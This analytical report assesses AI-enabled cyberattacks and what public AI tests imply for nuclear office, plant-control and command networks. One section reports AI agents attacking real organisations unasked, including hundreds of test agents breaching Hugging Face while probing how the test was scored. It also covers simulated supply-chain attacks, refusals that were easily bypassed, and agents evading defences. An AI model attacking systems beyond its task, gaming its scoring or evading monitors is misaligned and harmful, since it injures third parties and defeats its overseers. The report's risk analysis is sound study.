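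The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. Late in November, Italy and Switzerland also warned of autonomous AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure organisations, as reported in Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). An attack on such an organisation may involve only its office network, as the Mexican case did.

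### Test agents that attacked real organisations

In the attacks above, people deliberately used AI to break in. In other incidents during 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. These incidents provide evidence about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, as well as capability.

The largest incident began during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

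METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their behavior resembles GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's software tests, except that at Hugging Face the agents went outside the test environment and harmed a third party.

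About 58% of the agents took part, but this is a poor estimate of how often an agent would attack a company without being asked, because the agents were in contact and one agent's plan could spread to hundreds of others. For that purpose, the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Tests that run a single agent can't reveal this kind of spread.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

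The misconfiguration makes these cases harder to interpret. A model that mistakes a real company for part of a simulation may be following its instructions as it understands them, which would be a different failing from knowingly attacking an outsider. The breaches are clearer evidence of capability. Nobody had set up these organisations to be vulnerable, so the breaches suggest that success in tests can carry over to real targets. But Anthropic's disclosure doesn't establish how well the organisations were defended, or how many others the models might have tried and failed to enter.

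Incidents have also involved government services, including the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to BetaKit, the research organisation Transluce warned in early October that it had detected an apparent attempt by an AI system to breach Library and Archives Canada. An attempt is much weaker evidence than a breach that an AI system can break into a network, but it can be equally good evidence that the system is inclined to try.

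### How often do models attack unasked?

Unlike the incidents, tests can provide a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs included at least one (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%). The actions were clustered, since 19 actions spread at random across the runs would have affected about 18 of them instead of 10. Either some tasks were more likely to lead to this behaviour, or an agent that had overstepped once was more likely to do so again.

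In September 2026, AISI reported a more serious result from a fully simulated environment. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they rely on. Nobody had asked it to attack, and the targets were outside its assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

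Both rates are consistent with 48 runs per model, which would mean Astra completed 14 attacks and Sol completed three. If the two models were equally likely to complete the attack, Astra would account for at least 14 of the 17 only about 0.3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But it may not be a difference in propensity, because Sol might have attempted as many attacks as Astra and failed at more of them. A count of each model's attempts would distinguish between these explanations.

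OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate systems for detecting dangerous use, were off during the test, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the released product attacks someone. The test was also a simulation, and a model that recognises this might take risks it would avoid on a real network, or it might behave better than usual, as Shevlane and colleagues warned.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that the behaviour in the AISI result is not limited to simulations. Together, they are good evidence that capable agents sometimes attack systems outside their task. They don't show reliably how often this happens in everyday use, because most known cases come from security tests, where the agents had hacking tools or instructions to attack something. An agent summarising documents may behave very differently.

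This kind of risk doesn't require an attacker with a motive. An organisation could become a target because it was connected to something an agent needed for its task. Company thresholds based on how much a model helps a novice or expert attacker would not cover this risk, because there may be no human attacker.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

On 3 November 2026, the NCSC published a forecast for the UK's critical national infrastructure. It is "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers will use AI-powered malicious software in attacks by 2028, the NCSC said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The forecast concerns ransomware, which locks an organisation's files or systems until the organisation pays. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" usually means a probability of about 80% to 90%.

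The infrastructure includes energy, transport, defence, food, healthcare and finance, according to Eastern Eye. The NCSC also thinks Russia and China are highly likely to use AI more routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. States have different aims from ransomware gangs and may prefer to stay hidden in a network for years.

An earlier NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2027, said it was "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and other groups the ability to break into networks. Anthropic's account of how GTG-1002's methods spread suggests that this was already happening by August 2026. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI, reports that in June 2026 the NCSC thought it "likely" that attackers would use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure. "Likely" is a weaker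 term than "highly likely", but the two forecasts describe different events, so the change of wording doesn't show that the agency became more worried between June and November.

The November forecast could come true without much physical harm. It might be enough for a gang to encrypt the office files of one hospital or power company without reaching any machinery. But attackers can already cause physical damage through poorly protected equipment. In October, hackers changed the refrigeration controls at French supermarkets, and some units rose above 50°C, according to Eastern Eye. The article doesn't say that the hackers used AI.

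The probability of such an attack can also be high for the whole country but low for each organisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 infrastructure organisations each had an independent 0.2% chance of being attacked in this way by 2028. The chance of at least one attack would be about 86% (1 − 0.998^1000). A nuclear plant operator therefore can't estimate its own risk from the national forecast alone, and would need to know how exposed its networks are and how well it has protected them in the past.

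## The public record on the security of nuclear-related networks

Nuclear operators can find out how exposed their own networks are, but outsiders have to infer this from audits, disclosed incidents, histories of past operations and expert analysis, because governments keep most of the details secret. Even a US Senate committee's request for a review of nuclear weapons cybersecurity was in a classified annex.

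All of these sources have weaknesses. Auditors get inside access but publish mostly about management. An organisation that discloses a breach is often the only one that knows how far the intruders got, and it has reasons to understate the breach. Historians of secret operations depend on unnamed officials, and analysts without security clearance have to infer from how such systems generally work. It therefore matters whether a claim is official (a government, regulator or operator made it on the record), reported (journalists or researchers made it, often from unnamed sources) or inferred.

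### Breaches of nuclear agencies and their contractors

In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into many organisations. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) based its report of the breach on one unnamed person. Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reported that the department's press secretary then confirmed it.

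How much the hackers learned is less certain. The department told ProPublica that it was "minimally impacted" and knew of no sensitive or classified information that the hackers had compromised, which does not rule out that they took some. CISA warned that the flaws gave attackers full access to SharePoint content, so the hackers may have been able to read ordinary documents on any server they entered. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored groups.

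The breach does not necessarily show careless maintenance. Microsoft found that hackers were using the flaws by 7 July. It released a patch on 8 July, but the hackers got around it, and Microsoft had to issue another. The Energy Department dated the first effects on its systems to 18 July. An owner who installed the first patch on the day it came out could still have been exposed on that date.

Hackers also reportedly breached the Kansas City National Security Campus, which according to NNSA makes over 80% of the non-nuclear components for US nuclear weapons. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, which relays an article from CSO Online, dates the intrusion to August 2025 and links it to either Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals. Eberly, in *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*, dates it to July and writes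 that the attackers reportedly reached only IT systems. Neither account reports that anyone moved from the IT systems to those that run the production machinery, so any danger to that machinery is inferred from how close the two kinds of system are.

*Administrația Națională pentru Securitate Nucleară din SUA, atacată de hackeri* reports that hackers also breached NNSA in 2020, through SolarWinds, a supplier of network-management software. The Energy Department said at the time that the malicious software had reached only business networks.

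Some official findings of poor security involve no known break-in. In 2024, a court fined the company that runs Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 for cybersecurity failings between 2019 and 2023. The regulator said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them. In October 2026, the US Department of Energy listed an enforcement case over classified information at a laboratory of the Nevada National Security Sites, although such cases can involve mishandled papers as well as computers.

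Nuclear information can also leak from a company that doesn't run a nuclear site. In 2026, the ransomware group World Leaks posted 858,000 files that it said came from Reliance Group, a contractor at India's Kudankulam nuclear plant. About 19,000 of them related to the plant and purportedly included blueprints, supplier details and inspection records, according to the Reuters report *Files relating to India’s largest nuclear power plant Kudankulam exposed* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Reliance confirmed a "partial breach" of its data on a server at an outside data centre. Reuters could not verify that the files were authentic.

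Nickolas Roth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that advises governments, told Reuters that the leak could pose a serious risk to the plant's safety. The operator replied that Reliance's contract covered ordinary service facilities and that the files contained nothing about nuclear safety (Manikantan, *No Data Was Stolen From Kudankulam*, 2026). Inspection records and supplier details could still help an attacker choose whom to deceive or which supplier to break into next, even if the operator is right that nobody could use the files to interfere with a reactor. Révolution Énergétique's *La plus grande centrale nucléaire indienne a été piratée* (2026) states in its headline that the plant itself was hacked, which the evidence does not show.

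### What auditors found at the US weapons sites

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published the most detailed official account of cybersecurity in a nuclear weapons complex. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked whether NNSA and the seven contractors that run its sites had six basic practices in place. These were assigning responsibilities, having a strategy for managing risk, keeping policies up to date, assessing risks, identifying protections that systems can share, and monitoring continuously.

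| Type of system | Examples | Practices in place in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional IT | Computers used to design weapons | Four of six at NNSA, three of six at the contractors |
| Operational technology (OT) | Manufacturing equipment, building controls | None fully in place at NNSA |
| Nuclear weapons IT | Computers inside weapons or connected to them | Most in place or under way at NNSA |

Three of the seven contractors did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. GAO concluded that NNSA had little assurance that sensitive information held by subcontractors was well protected. The Kudankulam leak in India is an example of what can go wrong.

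OT was the weakest area partly because the sites had so much of it. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reported NNSA's estimate that its eight sites could have hundreds of thousands of OT systems. The Kansas City site alone had about 46,000 for designing and making components. NNSA was still early in listing them and had started with each site's most important capability.

By May 2023, the Nevada site had broken down its most critical capability into individual systems, assessed the risks to each and identified ways to reduce them. Los Alamos and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee had each completed an assessment of selected equipment. Four other sites had started one, and Sandia had postponed its own. An assessment could take up to a year. An organisation without a full list of its equipment can't be sure that all of it is patched or isolated.

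NNSA officials considered the weapons themselves a smaller problem. They told GAO that the older weapons contain little at-risk IT because they were designed decades ago, but that the newer weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. NNSA had found that it lacked a realistic model of how an attacker might threaten its weapons, and was developing one.

GAO has since closed all nine of its 2022 recommendations as implemented. This is real progress, but most of the evidence for it is revised directives, strategies and guidance. On OT, for example, GAO asked NNSA to identify the resources it would need to put the basic practices in place, and closed the recommendation after NNSA did so in a February 2024 business case. That doesn't show that NNSA has put the practices in place, much less that they would stop an intruder.

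### How civil plants separate their systems

Reactor designers separated safety systems from control systems long before cyberattacks became a concern. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) design criteria require the protection system to remain reliable and independent if any single part of the control system fails. For example, a faulty pump controller must not prevent the reactor from shutting down.

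That rule was written for accidents, in which independent parts rarely fail together. An attacker could try to make them fail together, so since 2009 the NRC has also required operators to protect their digital safety, security and emergency-response systems from cyberattack.

Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes one acceptable way to protect a plant's networks from cyberattack. The plant arranges its networks in layers, with the safety systems in the most protected one. Data can leave the inner layers through hardware that physically allows traffic in only one direction, so engineers in an office can see the reactor's readings but can't send commands back over the same link. Operators can propose other arrangements. Rules differ between countries, and although the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends similar zones, its member states decide what to require.

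Engineers still have to bring in updates and repair tools by hand, as they do with an air gap, so the NRC's guidance also covers portable devices.

### What past incidents at civil plants reached

In January 2003, a fast-spreading computer worm called Slammer infected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It arrived through a contractor's network connection and spread from the business network to the plant network. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told other operators in a notice that a display of important safety readings was unavailable for almost five hours and the plant's main process computer for about six.

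The Slammer worm spread to whatever it could infect, so its infection of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was not a deliberate attack. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. The worm deprived operators of some information about the plant, but they had older analogue instruments to fall back on. It did not reach the equipment that shuts the reactor down, and the reactor had been shut down for repairs since the previous year.

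The table lists this incident and four later ones.

| Incident | What the attackers or software reached | What they are not known to have reached | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, United States, 2003 | Plant network, including a safety display | Reactor shutdown equipment | Official: regulator's notice |
| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, South Korea, 2014 | Design documents and staff data | Reactor controls | Official: operator and prosecutors |
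| Gundremmingen, Germany, 2016 | A computer that displayed data on moving fuel | The reactor's controls | Official: operator's statement |
| Wolf Creek, United States, 2017 | Business network | Plant controls | Official but unproven: US indictment |
| Kudankulam, India, 2019 | A computer on the administrative network | Plant controls | Official: operator's statement |

In October 2019, the Kudankulam plant first denied that it had been attacked. A day later, its parent company confirmed finding malicious software on an internet-connected computer used for administrative work. Security researchers linked the software to North Korea. Révolution Énergétique treats that link as settled, but the company's statement did not name an attacker. The initial denial is a reason to treat operators' early statements with some caution.

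In all five cases, the attackers or the software either failed to reach a reactor's safety systems or are not publicly known to have reached them. This is what separation is supposed to achieve, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the operators were often the main source and some attackers may have wanted only documents. The list also leaves out any incident that a government has kept secret. It can't be used to calculate how often an attack on a plant's controls would fail, because nobody knows how many attackers tried.

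Attackers have caused more disruption at other kinds of power station. Révolution Énergétique reports that an attack by Iranian hackers in July 2026 stopped a British power station for almost four days, without affecting the national grid. The article doesn't describe it as a nuclear plant.

### Stuxnet: sabotage at an isolated site

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the clearest case of hackers causing physical damage at a nuclear site. The plant's centrifuges, which spin at high speed to separate different forms of uranium, were on a network isolated from the internet. Stuxnet still reached the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges and caused some of them to fail.

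Iran's president confirmed part of this account in November 2010, when he said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Outside analysts used inspectors' records to estimate the number at about 1,000. Journalists have reported in detail that the United States and Israel were responsible, and most experts accept this, but neither government has formally acknowledged it.

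Security researchers found signs that work on an early version of the software had begun by 2005, and most of the known damage took place in 2009 and 2010. The attackers needed to know which equipment the Natanz plant used, how it was set up and how the centrifuges would respond. According to press reports, they tested the software on centrifuges of the same type. Huib Modderkolk and Kim Zetter reported in Yahoo News in 2019 that a person recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied information from inside the plant and helped get the software into it.

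Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a survey for the think tank RUSI, stresses the limits of what Stuxnet achieved. It took many years of work and considerable expertise, but it did limited damage and killed nobody, and enrichment at Natanz continued. The software also spread to computers outside the plant, and security companies discovered it in 2010 and published analyses of how it worked.

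Stuxnet shows that physical isolation can't guarantee safety, even at a site that a government badly wants to protect. But it is also the best evidence that such an attack requires much more than programming, since the attackers relied on human sources, detailed knowledge of the equipment and a way to carry the software inside. A single case can't show whether all of this was necessary, or whether a less ambitious group could have caused cruder damage without some of it.

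### Nuclear command: a fault that looked like a possible attack

No public record describes a successful cyberattack on the systems that carry orders to a country's nuclear forces. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because both the attacker and a government that discovered the attack would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

The best-known failure in these systems was an accident. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, then one-ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missiles, for just under an hour. The Air Force traced the problem to a hardware fault and found no sign of an attack. But the crews couldn't know this when they first lost contact, and the same fault would have been much more alarming during a crisis.

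The Air Force said it could still have commanded the missiles from the air. It tests this backup regularly. In September 2026, crews aboard a Navy aircraft sent test commands to missile sites in Montana that engineers had isolated for the exercise, according to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*. The test checked whether orders would get through if the ground control centres were lost. It was not designed to show whether an intruder could interfere with the orders or the aircraft's systems.

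In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO looked at US weapons more broadly and reported that military testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the major weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, a two-person team gained full control of a system within a day. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. GAO did not name the systems, so inferring that NC3 has similar flaws would not be very safe. The tests do show that military systems can have poor security despite high stakes and secrecy.

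Hackers have also got into less sensitive military networks. In early 2026, they breached Cloud One, which the Air Force uses for work including logistics, maintenance records and weapons tracking. An unnamed person told the Associated Press that the breach did not affect mission-critical or classified systems (*Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, 2026). The Air Force declined to comment on the status of specific systems.

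### What hackers could and could not do to nuclear command

Futter warns against treating every "cyberattack" on nuclear weapons as the same kind of threat. The term can cover a nuisance, the theft of secrets, sabotage or an attempt to start a war. Powerful states are much more likely than others to be capable of the more serious kinds. An attacker might tamper with equipment, change the software that runs it, or corrupt the information people use to make decisions.

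Futter also counts the ordinary problems of complicated computer systems, such as badly written software, as part of the challenge. The 2010 fault would fit this broad definition, even though nobody caused it on purpose. Futter concludes that hacking worsens the old difficulties of managing nuclear weapons but doesn't fundamentally change them.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) explains in more detail why controlling such a system would be hard. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Designers try to ensure both with backup communications, several ways of authenticating orders, and drilled procedures. An attacker who altered one channel might find that another contradicted it.

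According to Lindsay, an attacker would need:

- long reconnaissance to gather detailed intelligence about the system
- specialist knowledge of that country's command systems and weapons
- tests and rehearsals, so that commanders could trust the operation to work
- an understanding of how the people on the other side would react when something went wrong
- a way to follow the intrusion's progress, send it new instructions and find out whether the defenders had noticed.

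These tasks would be difficult even for agencies such as the US National Security Agency and the CIA. Lindsay points out that Stuxnet took many years even though it attacked only nuclear fuel production, and he expects an operation against working nuclear forces to be harder. He thinks terrorists and other non-state groups are unlikely to have much ability to carry out such an operation. The most likely attackers are other nuclear powers, because a country would want its own nuclear forces to fall back on if the operation failed or was discovered.

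Lindsay gives some reasons to think that states would be willing to attack nuclear-related networks. In a Cold War programme called Canopy Wing, the United States planned to disrupt Soviet command systems. More recently, it may have manipulated data inside North Korean missile systems, although this rests on press reports. In 2013, the head of US Strategic Command said he was "very concerned" about a possible cyberattack on nuclear command and control.

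Lindsay's argument is persuasive about secret and reliable control, but he mostly inferred it from other intelligence operations because he could not inspect the systems. It is much less reassuring about cruder interference, and he worries that even an intrusion meant only for spying could look like preparation for an attack. He wrote in 2019, when no AI agent could carry out a long intrusion by itself.

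### Replacing old equipment

Some older nuclear systems owe part of their security to their age. A US Air Force system that passes messages to nuclear forces ran on a computer from the 1970s and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, when the Air Force replaced the disks with modern storage. The system had no internet connection, and few outsiders would have known how to use it. But keeping old equipment indefinitely is risky, because it becomes hard to repair as parts run out and the people who understand it retire.

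The United States is now modernising NC3 as a whole. Lindsay lists benefits of newer technology, including better sensors, stronger authentication of orders and monitoring that can detect errors or tampering. Networks that connect several command centres could also keep working even if one centre is destroyed. But the newer technology also makes the system more complicated, with more places for an attacker to try and more ways to fail. Using different kinds of equipment for backups can prevent one flaw from affecting everything, but it makes the system harder to build and maintain.

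AI may become part of these systems too. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could change how they process, verify and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

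Modernisation also makes the public record a less reliable guide. The 2010 missile fault involved equipment that the Air Force plans to replace, and what NNSA officials said about the old warheads may not be true of the designs due after 2030. The new systems may be better protected, but they don't yet have a history of incidents for outsiders to judge by.

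## What the tests imply for each kind of nuclear network

None of the public tests of AI models appears to have used a replica of a nuclear network. Zero Energy represents a research company, and Booz Allen's laboratory imitates a factory. The processes in PLCBench involve tanks and a heater, and CritBench simulates an electricity substation. In late November 2026, no title on AISI's public list of posts mentioned a nuclear network, although that list covers only one institute.

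Governments may have run such tests in secret, but very little is known about classified testing. NNSA has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since 2024, but its aim was to find out whether they reveal information that would help someone build a nuclear weapon, not whether they can break into a network. The Department of Energy intends its Stormbreaker tool for national laboratories as well as power companies, so a weapons laboratory could presumably use it to test a model against a copy of its own equipment. Whether any laboratory has done so is not public.

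Any conclusion about nuclear networks is an inference from tests on other systems. Its reliability depends on how closely the test conditions match those in nuclear networks.

### Starting position, defenders and stealth

In AISI's company ranges and in PLCBench, the agent starts with a connection to the target network. A real attacker would first have to get in and then, in AISI's words as quoted by Mathur, "avoid or outpace" any security team. Getting into an office network may be a modest extra step, since these networks handle e-mail and often allow remote access, and hackers entered NNSA's through SharePoint in 2025. Reactor controls and NC3 have far fewer outside connections, so a test that starts inside the network leaves out a much larger part of the problem.

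Very few tests have included defenders who respond, and no public test has pitted the newest models against a capable human security team. Nuclear organisations presumably have security teams, though their quality is mostly unknown.

Defenders matter more when the attacker is easier to notice. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. That assessment may be out of date, because it came shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and months before the Astra models appeared.

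Since then, agents in Liu and colleagues' benchmark and in AISI's test on its own platform have got past some automated defences but set off others. At least one group of real attackers has also used agents to help it evade security software. No public result shows how often a real security team would notice an Astra model.

Whether an intruder is caught could depend heavily on the defenders. As a rough illustration with invented rates, if they had a 5% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, an intrusion as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy (15.4 hours) would go unnoticed about 45% of the time (0.95^15.4). With a 20% hourly chance, it would go unnoticed about 3% of the time. A patient spy could also spread the same activity over months, which might make it harder to spot. The tests provide little evidence of how well models would do this, because the agents had no reason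 to go slowly.

### Unfamiliar equipment, practice and effects

Most of the software in the tests is widely used, and models were trained on a great deal of text about it. Lindsay points out that cyber operations rely on shared commercial technology, while nuclear forces use specialised technology under tight control. That difference should help the defenders of nuclear forces. The NCSC found in March that models did much worse in phases of an attack for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering. In PLCBench, though, unfamiliar controllers stopped the weaker models much more often than they stopped GPT-5.5.

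Age alone is a poor guide to how hard a system is to attack. An old commercial product that no longer gets patches may be an easy target, because its flaws are public. A decades-old system built for one military customer, with almost nothing written about it, is probably much harder to attack. Agahi notes that the United States is replacing some of its old nuclear command equipment. If the new parts are closer to commercial products, the equipment will lose some of the protection that comes from obscurity.

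Agents also rely heavily on trial and error. The Astra models made progress on Zero Energy by designing experiments and learning from the results. An agent outside an isolated network can't see the results of its experiments, and on a live network a failed experiment may expose the attacker. A state could partly avoid this problem by building a replica, as Stuxnet's makers reportedly did. The replica would give an agent the quick feedback it works best with. But the state would first need to know enough about the real system to copy it, and the copy could go out of date. Lindsay notes that militaries change their systems once a war starts, for example by switching to modes they have kept in reserve.

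The tests also stop at different points. Zero Energy ended with administrator rights, which would be enough for many intruders in an office network. PLCBench continued until there was a physical effect, though only in small simulated processes. No public test covers the effects that matter most in NC3, such as distorting a warning or delaying an order.

### Who can get an unrestricted model?

AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. An attacker might get around such safeguards by deceiving a commercial model, as GTG-1002 did, or by downloading an open-weight model and removing its safeguards.

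AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from AISI's narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, but a range is closer to a real intrusion than the narrow tasks are.

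Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around its refusals easily. Cost wasn't much of an obstacle either. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, averaged 17 of the 32 steps on a simulated company network in July 2026, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, but that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative. If the network was The Last Ones, which fits the description, Opus 4.6, released in February, had reached a similar average (16 steps). That would put Kimi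 K3 about five months behind, which is within AISI's range.

If open-weight models continue to lag by the same amount, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC's Peter Haigh puts the lag at four to six months, according to Help Net Security. But AISI warns that its finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers will be able to match the sudden jumps seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the wait could be longer.

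Some governments may not have to wait. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced models. An intelligence agency in either country might be able to get an unrestricted model from a domestic developer, though this is an inference. The possibility matters because both countries have nuclear weapons, and Lindsay expects the most likely attackers on NC3 to be other nuclear powers.

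### The five abilities and the evidence for them

Shevlane and colleagues' checklist gives a quick view of which abilities have good evidence behind them.

| Ability | Verdict | Best evidence | Missing for nuclear networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Shown | Models found flaws in widely used software that its makers then patched | Tests on secret or specialised software |
| Writing exploits | Shown, but not reliable against strong defences | Mythos Preview solved 45 ExploitGym tasks with standard defences on | Tests without source code, on nuclear equipment |
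| Deciding well after gaining access | Partly shown | Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run | Tests with defenders who respond, on isolated or layered networks |
| Evading detection | Partly shown | Agents got past some automated defences | Tests against a capable security team |
| Planting subtle bugs | Not tested against human reviewers | GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations | Evidence that reviewers would miss a planted flaw |

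In Irregular's exploit tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the challenges in the top "elite" grade. The improvement over Sol is large, but Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the grades may not measure difficulty very well. The elite challenges may be the closest to a well-protected nuclear system, but that is a guess, since Irregular doesn't describe them as nuclear. Irregular also tests evasion, but in small, separate tasks that don't show whether a model could stay hidden throughout a long intrusion.

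The lack of evidence on planted bugs is a particular problem for isolated networks, because they still take in outside software. In December 2025, AISI described a test of systems that monitor coding agents for sabotage. Such work is more relevant to planted bugs than the supply-chain simulations are, but it tests automated monitors and predates the most capable models. A nuclear organisation can't conclude from a lack of tests that models are bad at planting bugs.

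### Office and research networks

The tests apply most directly to the offices and laboratories of nuclear organisations, which use much the same software as other large employers. Zero Energy may resemble some of them more than it resembles a typical company, because it has no cloud services. That is unusual for a company but may be less so for a government laboratory that does sensitive research.

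This resemblance is an inference from the design, and it probably doesn't hold for every nuclear organisation. The US Department of Energy said its wide use of Microsoft's cloud helped limit the SharePoint breach. The Air Force also does some work in the cloud.

Even a network with the same layout as Zero Energy could be easier or harder to attack. Forgotten machines, careless users and the kind of gaps in basic security practice that GAO found at NNSA's contractors could make it easier, while an alert security team and strict separation between ordinary and classified work could make it harder.

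The most reasonable inference is that an unrestricted model like GPT-6.2 Astra could take over some nuclear-related office networks without human help, if it had a way in and nobody responded in time. Haigh thinks something similar is possible, and perhaps likely, for some British company networks. Nothing in the public record suggests that the unclassified networks of nuclear agencies are all much better protected. The inference is less certain for classified networks, because their isolation removes both the easy way in and the feedback that agents rely on.

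Hackers were already breaking into these office networks without help from such models, so AI would mainly make intrusions cheaper and more frequent. Small contractors may be the most exposed. In its assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected that a divide would "almost certainly" open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that are more vulnerable. Subcontractors seem more likely than the weapons laboratories to be in the vulnerable group, since they have less money for security and some of NNSA's contractors did not believe they had to oversee their subcontractors.

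### Plant control and safety systems

An attacker who could already reach a plant's ordinary controllers would get substantial help from a current model. PLCBench and Booz Allen's tests support this for small processes and laboratory equipment. Extending the conclusion to a working power station, where operators are watching and many more variables are linked, is an inference.

Where one-way links protect a nuclear plant's controllers, even a more skilful model can't send commands to the controllers through those links, because the limit is physical. The attacker would need another way in, such as a supplier, an insider, or a connection that nobody at the plant knows about. Zero Energy's builders overlooked an opening of that kind.

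The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear energy laboratory, argues that defenders can't rely indefinitely on being more skilled than their attackers. It thinks models such as Mythos Preview may be bringing the limit of that approach closer. If that is right, it becomes more valuable to have protections that don't depend on anyone's skill with computers, such as one-way links and mechanical safety devices that work whatever the software does.

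These arguments suggest a moderate increase in the risk of disruption to a nuclear plant's ordinary controls, mostly from attackers who have already gained access. A precautionary shutdown seems much more likely than damage to a reactor. Both judgements are inferences. No public test has tested a model against a reactor's separate safety systems, and no attacker is known to have reached those systems in the reported incidents at civil plants.

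The factories that make nuclear weapons may be easier to disrupt than reactors. The NCSC expects AI to increase the threat particularly to operational technology with weaker security, and GAO's 2022 review found that NNSA's security was weakest in its operational technology. That security may have improved since. An attacker who stopped a production line would not gain control of a weapon.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

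Fraise (2026) argues that AI adds to the gamble of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence is a gamble because warnings, orders and weapons all have to work as leaders expect, under conditions that nobody can fully test in advance. Each new way to interfere with them increases the risk. The spread of advanced hacking ability would increase it by adding more possible intruders.

War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* makes the much stronger claim that Mythos Preview has shattered the barrier between states' hackers and everyone else. The evidence partly supports this. RAND's experiment with AI agents suggests that novices can do more than before, and open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

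But the article also treats the model's 72.4% score against a weakened version of Firefox as its general rate of turning known flaws into working exploits. The model's rate was 17.5% on ExploitGym, which covers a much wider range of flaws. An operation against NC3 would also require more than writing exploits.

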